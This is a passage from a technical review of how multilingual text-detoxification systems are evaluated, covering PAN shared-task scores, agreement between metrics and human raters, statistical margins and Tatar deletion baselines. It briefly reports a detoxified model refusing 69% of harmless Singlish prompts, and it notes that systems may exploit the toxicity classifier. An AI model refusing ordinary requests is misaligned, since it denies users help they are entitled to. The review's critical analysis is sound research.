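| Team cake (prompted Kimi) | 0.316 | 0.654 | 0.408 | 0.907 |
| ToxiCleanse RL (PPO) | – | – | 0.504 | 0.889 |
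| Delete | 0.302 | 0.560 | 0.447 | 0.470 |
| mT5 baseline | 0.315 | 0.541 | 0.418 | 0.677 |
| Backtranslation | 0.205 | 0.411 | 0.506 | 0.726 |

SmurfCat had the best automatic score in every language, tying for first in Chinese. Human raters ranked it second overall and first only in Ukrainian. In Hindi, its automatic score was higher than that of the human rewrites (0.355 against 0.298), but raters gave it 0.683 and the human rewrites 0.965. In Chinese, the human rewrites scored 0.201 on the automatic metrics and 0.925 with raters. The most striking reversal was in English, where Team cake scored below simple word deletion on the automatic metrics, but raters ranked Team cake first and deletion last.

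The two leaderboards disagree more in some languages than in others. The next table gives the rank correlation between them for each language, calculated from the published scores of the 18 systems (15 teams and three baselines) that have human results in all nine languages. A value of 1 would mean that both leaderboards rank the systems in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two rankings are unrelated.

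| Language | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| German | 0.80 |
| Arabic | 0.78 |
| Ukrainian | 0.74 |
| Hindi | 0.66 |
| Spanish | 0.65 |
| Russian | 0.65 |
| Amharic | 0.57 |
| Chinese | 0.25 |
| English | 0.06 |

With only 18 systems, the differences among the first seven languages could be due to chance, but the gap between German and English is too large to be. In English, the automatic ranking barely predicted which systems people preferred. One likely reason is that several of the raters' favourites were large prompted models, which tend to paraphrase freely, and ChrF penalises paraphrasing. Dementieva and colleagues add that the public leaderboard led some teams to optimise for the metrics.

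ToxiCleanse RL entered the human evaluation only in English and Russian, where it scored 0.889 and 0.704. Its overall average of 0.177 counts the seven missing languages as zero, so it doesn't measure the quality of the system's output. It was described earlier as second in English, which matches the two-decimal scores on PAN's website, but the three-decimal scores put it third, 0.001 behind second place. The raters didn't score any output from the model before PPO, so these scores can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

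### Which metrics agree with native speakers

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) used the 2024 human ratings to test the metrics. It compared metric scores with human ratings for individual rewrites rather than averages for whole systems. This test is more relevant for a reward, because reinforcement learning depends on scoring good rewrites above bad ones, sentence by sentence.

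In all nine languages, the 2024 version of J correlated less well with human ratings than either alternative tested. ChrF measured fluency especially poorly, with correlations near zero in Arabic, German, Chinese, English and Ukrainian. xCOMET did better, but its correlations were weak in German and Hindi and only moderate in Amharic and Russian. These results contradict Dang and D'Elia's statement that xCOMET had shown near-perfect correlation with human fluency ratings.

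For meaning, the old method, which compares the rewrite only with the source, had the highest correlation with human ratings in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi. PAN's new SIM, which also compares the rewrite with a human one, had a lower correlation in those languages. Protasov and colleagues suggest that raters may have favoured text close to the original. If so, the raters too gave some good paraphrases low marks for meaning.

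In every language except English, comparing the classifier's toxicity scores for the source, the output and a human rewrite worked better than scoring the output alone. However, this comparison beat the untuned language-model judges only in Chinese. GPT-4.1 mini did well in all nine languages. A Llama 3.1 8B judge trained on the human ratings did best in five of them (Amharic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian).

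Protasov and colleagues trained that judge on the outputs of 14 systems and tested it on those of six others. But all the systems had rewritten the same 100 sentences per language, so the source sentences in the test were also in the training data, and the judge might do worse on new ones.

Other studies of this kind cover fewer languages. *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (2023) chose metrics for English and Russian by their correlation with manual ratings, and *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) examined detoxification in English and Hindi.

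### A judge model instead of raters in 2025

The 2025 competition added six languages, including Tatar, with 600 test sentences each and no training pairs. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes two leaderboards, one using the revised metrics and one using a judge model. Neither used new human ratings of the systems' outputs.

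Their description settles the question about the toxicity formula that Dang and D'Elia printed. An output scored as less toxic than the human rewrite gets the maximum score, and one scored as more toxic than the source gets zero.

The judge was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on human ratings from the 2024 competition and an earlier Russian one. Those ratings didn't include the six new languages, and nobody could check the judge against native speakers of those languages. It scored toxicity and meaning but not fluency. Of the 12,279 training examples, 11,295 had a positive fluency label, so a model could be right 92% of the time by calling every text fluent, and the trained models did this. Untrained judges had correlations below 0.35 with human fluency ratings, and Dementieva and colleagues considered none of them suitable for judging fluency.

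The test sets also differ in ways that make scores hard to compare between languages. For French, a language model removed sentences it classified as impossible to rewrite, including about half of the highly toxic ones from one source but only 22% of the less toxic ones. The Japanese annotator went through 3,488 sentences to find 600 that could be rewritten. People produced the Hebrew rewrites by correcting language-model outputs, which could favour systems that write in a similar style.

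Dang and D'Elia claim first place in the automatic ranking for languages with and without training pairs. Their J score was 0.802 in French but 0.446 in Amharic, where they came eighth. The average is therefore of little use to someone choosing a system for Amharic. The French score could partly reflect easier sentences.

### What 100 ratings can establish

Suppose native speakers judge 80 of 100 rewrites to be good. The usual 95% interval for the true share is

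$$0.80\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{100}}=0.80\pm0.078$$

or roughly 72% to 88%. If a second system gets 85 good rewrites on a separate sample of 100, the margin for the difference is about 10.5 points, so the five-point lead could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 85%, a team would need about 900 texts per system.

Rating both systems on the same sentences makes better use of the raters' time. Suppose one system produces 80 good rewrites out of 100 and the other produces 88. If the systems were rated on separate samples, this eight-point difference is within the margin of error of about ten points. If they were rated on the same 100 sentences, the comparison depends on how often their results differ. Suppose only the second system succeeds on ten sentences and only the first succeeds on two. Equally good systems would produce a split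 at least this uneven about 4% of the time, so the result is reasonable evidence that the second system is better.

The next table applies cautious margins to the 2024 human scores. The margins are calculated as if every rewrite scored either 0 or 1 and each system rewrote different sentences, so the true margins are probably smaller.

| Comparison | Difference in human J | Margin | Established? |
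|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiCleanse RL and the best system, English | 0.018 | 0.084 | No |
| ToxiCleanse RL and SmurfCat, English | 0.057 | 0.096 | No |
| ToxiCleanse RL and ParaDetox's BART model, English | 0.163 | 0.107 | Yes |
| ToxiCleanse RL and the best system, Russian | 0.135 | 0.115 | Yes |
| SomethingAwful and SmurfCat, nine languages | 0.033 | 0.039 | No |

In English, ToxiCleanse RL's ratings aren't clearly different from those of any other system in the top eight. In Russian it came seventh, but its true rank could be anywhere from second to twelfth. The ratings do show that people preferred its English rewrites to those of ParaDetox's BART model, although their automatic J scores were almost equal. Even the order of the top two teams overall isn't certain. The 20 systems in English make 190 possible pairs, so about nine or ten pairs would appear to differ by chance even if all the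 systems were equally good.

Human ratings are also noisy. The team nlp_enjoyers fine-tuned mT5 on the same data as PAN's mT5 baseline, and the automatic scores of the two systems differ by no more than 0.008 in any language, so their outputs were probably almost the same. But raters gave them 0.502 and 0.399 in Russian, and 0.698 and 0.608 in Amharic. If the outputs were the same, raters alone can produce a difference of about 0.1. Asking more people to rate each text, or giving some texts to two separate groups, would show how large this effect is.

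### Deleting words in Tatar

Word deletion is a useful baseline because it needs no training and ignores the sentence's meaning. If a system can't beat deletion in a language, there is little reason to use it for that language. In 2024, raters preferred deletion to PAN's fine-tuned mT5 model in Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic.

Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*. They rewrote 701 Tatar sentences, then used the 2025 metrics to test several systems on this new dataset and on PAN's 600 Tatar sentences. In the table, mT0 is a multilingual detoxification model, apparently SmurfCat's, with the best of three prompts. All columns except the last are for the new dataset.

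| System | STA | SIM | FL | J | J on PAN's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.896 | 0.854 | 0.825 |
| Tatoxa | 0.970 | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.680 | 0.695 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.860 | 0.825 | 0.660 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.897 | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.653 | 0.636 |
| mT0, then deletion | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.802 | 0.598 | 0.616 |
| Deletion alone | 0.800 | 0.895 | 0.815 | 0.585 | 0.579 |
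| mT0 alone | 0.742 | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.537 | 0.580 |

Deletion did better than mT0 on the new dataset and equally well on PAN's. Human raters had scored SmurfCat's model above deletion in all nine languages of the 2024 competition, which didn't include Tatar. Further training on 400 Tatar pairs raised mT0's score on the new dataset to 0.560, still below deletion. Comparing only the two versions of mT0 would have shown a gain in Tatar, but not that deleting words on a list scored higher.

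The metrics may overrate deletion, though. The native annotators detoxified only 60 of the 701 sentences by deletion alone and rewrote the others at least partly, yet deletion scored slightly higher than Tatoxa on xCOMET fluency. Alimova and colleagues report no human ratings of the systems' outputs, so it isn't clear whether Tatar speakers would find the shortened sentences acceptable.

How well deletion works also depends on its word list. PAN's lists have about 141,000 entries for Russian and 15,600 for Tatar, but 247 for German and 133 for Hindi. Beating deletion is a much weaker result when its list has only 133 entries, so a paper should give the size of the list along with the score.

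Tatoxa's lead also needs an independent check. Tatoxa generates 180 rewrites of each sentence and picks one by non-toxicity and similarity, apparently using the same classifier that supplies STA. If all 180 were toxic and each had an independent 2% chance of fooling the classifier, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98¹⁸⁰, or 97%. The similarity score limits which rewrites can be picked, but some of Tatoxa's high STA could still come from picking ones that fool the classifier. The human rewrites' perfect STA isn't evidence of quality either, because the 2025 formula compares them with themselves.

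Alimova and colleagues' conclusions about transfer are less certain than their paper suggests. They write that training on other languages works much worse than training on Tatar, but French pairs gave a J of 0.557, only 0.003 below Tatar pairs. They also say that only English, Spanish and Russian training failed to improve mT0, but training on any of 12 languages gave lower scores than mT0 had in their main results. Perhaps they used a different baseline for this experiment.

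Given this and the 2024 results, claims of progress in low-resource languages are hard to accept on J alone. They are much stronger if the system beats simply deleting the words on a good word list and native speakers also prefer its rewrites.

### Testing continuations with native speakers

For the continuation task, a team needs prompts as well as raters. The two main multilingual collections are RTP-LX and PolygloToxicityPrompts. RTP-LX, the human-adapted set in 28 languages described earlier, has more than 1,000 prompts per language or regional variety. Its labels cover harms such as insults, identity attacks and microaggressions. PolygloToxicityPrompts contains 425,000 prompts from naturally occurring text in 17 languages, according to Dan and colleagues.

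Adapted prompts make languages easier to compare because they present similar situations in each language, but they may leave out abuse that is specific to a place. Natural prompts are closer to what people write, but their topics and severity differ between languages, so a model can look more toxic in Korean than in Dutch only because the Korean prompts were harsher.

The native speakers' labels in RTP-LX can be used to check an automatic scorer. Perspective API had an F1 of 82 on the multilingual part. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss 18 of every 100 texts that native speakers considered harmful. That result is for the prompts, which are often openly abusive. Agreement could be lower for a detoxified model's continuations, where the remaining toxicity tends to be less obvious.

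A toxicity scorer can exaggerate an improvement if it misses a larger share of toxic text after training than before. Suppose 20% of a model's continuations are toxic before training, and the scorer catches 80% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is 18.4%. After training, 12% are toxic, but most of the insults are veiled and the scorer catches only 40% of the toxic continuations, so the measured rate is 7.4%. The measured rate has fallen by about 60%, while the true rate has fallen by 40%.

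Native speakers therefore need to rate samples from before and after training, mixed so that they can't tell which model wrote each one. The samples should include continuations that the scorer rated harmless, since any abuse it missed will be among them. After Perspective closes, comparing new models fairly with older ones on PolygloToxicityPrompts will also require rescoring the older models' continuations with its replacement.

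### What detoxification removes besides toxicity

Two 2021 studies of English-language models, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al.) and *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al.), found that detoxified models were worse at predicting text in African American English and text that mentioned minority groups. An average over ordinary English text would largely hide this loss.

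The same risk exists in other languages. Dan and colleagues warn that multilingual toxicity filters can misread local idioms, reclaimed slurs and features of dialect. The Singlish experiment measured one case of such suppression, in which DPO made the model refuse 69% of harmless prompts. But the multilingual reinforcement learning studies rarely measure losses by dialect, so their frequency is unknown.

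Even separate results for each language can hide poor results in one dialect. PAN's Arabic test set combines Levantine posts, Tunisian posts and comments translated from English, and PAN reports one score for all three. Suppose the three parts are the same size, and a system scores 0.50 on the Tunisian posts and 0.80 on each of the other two. Its overall Arabic score would be 0.70, and readers couldn't tell from it that the Tunisian rewrites were much worse.

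A rewrite can also lose the writer's spelling. Many Tatar speakers type with Russian letters because they lack a Tatar keyboard. For these sentences, Alimova and colleagues provide two reference rewrites, one in Russian letters and one in standard Tatar spelling, so that either spelling can match a reference. If the only reference used standard spelling, a generator could score lower for keeping the writer's own.

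A simple test for a rewriting model is to give it harmless sentences, which it should return unchanged. A team could collect 200 in the standard language, 200 in each major dialect and 200 that mention frequently attacked groups. If the model changes 4% of the standard sentences and 15% of the dialect ones, the 11-point difference is about twice its 95% margin of error. For a model that continues text, the team can compare perplexity on harmless text from each group before and after training. A rise of 3% for the standard language and 20% for a dialect would mean the model has become much worse at predicting how speakers of that dialect write. Raters who speak the dialect can then read the outputs and judge whether the changes matter.
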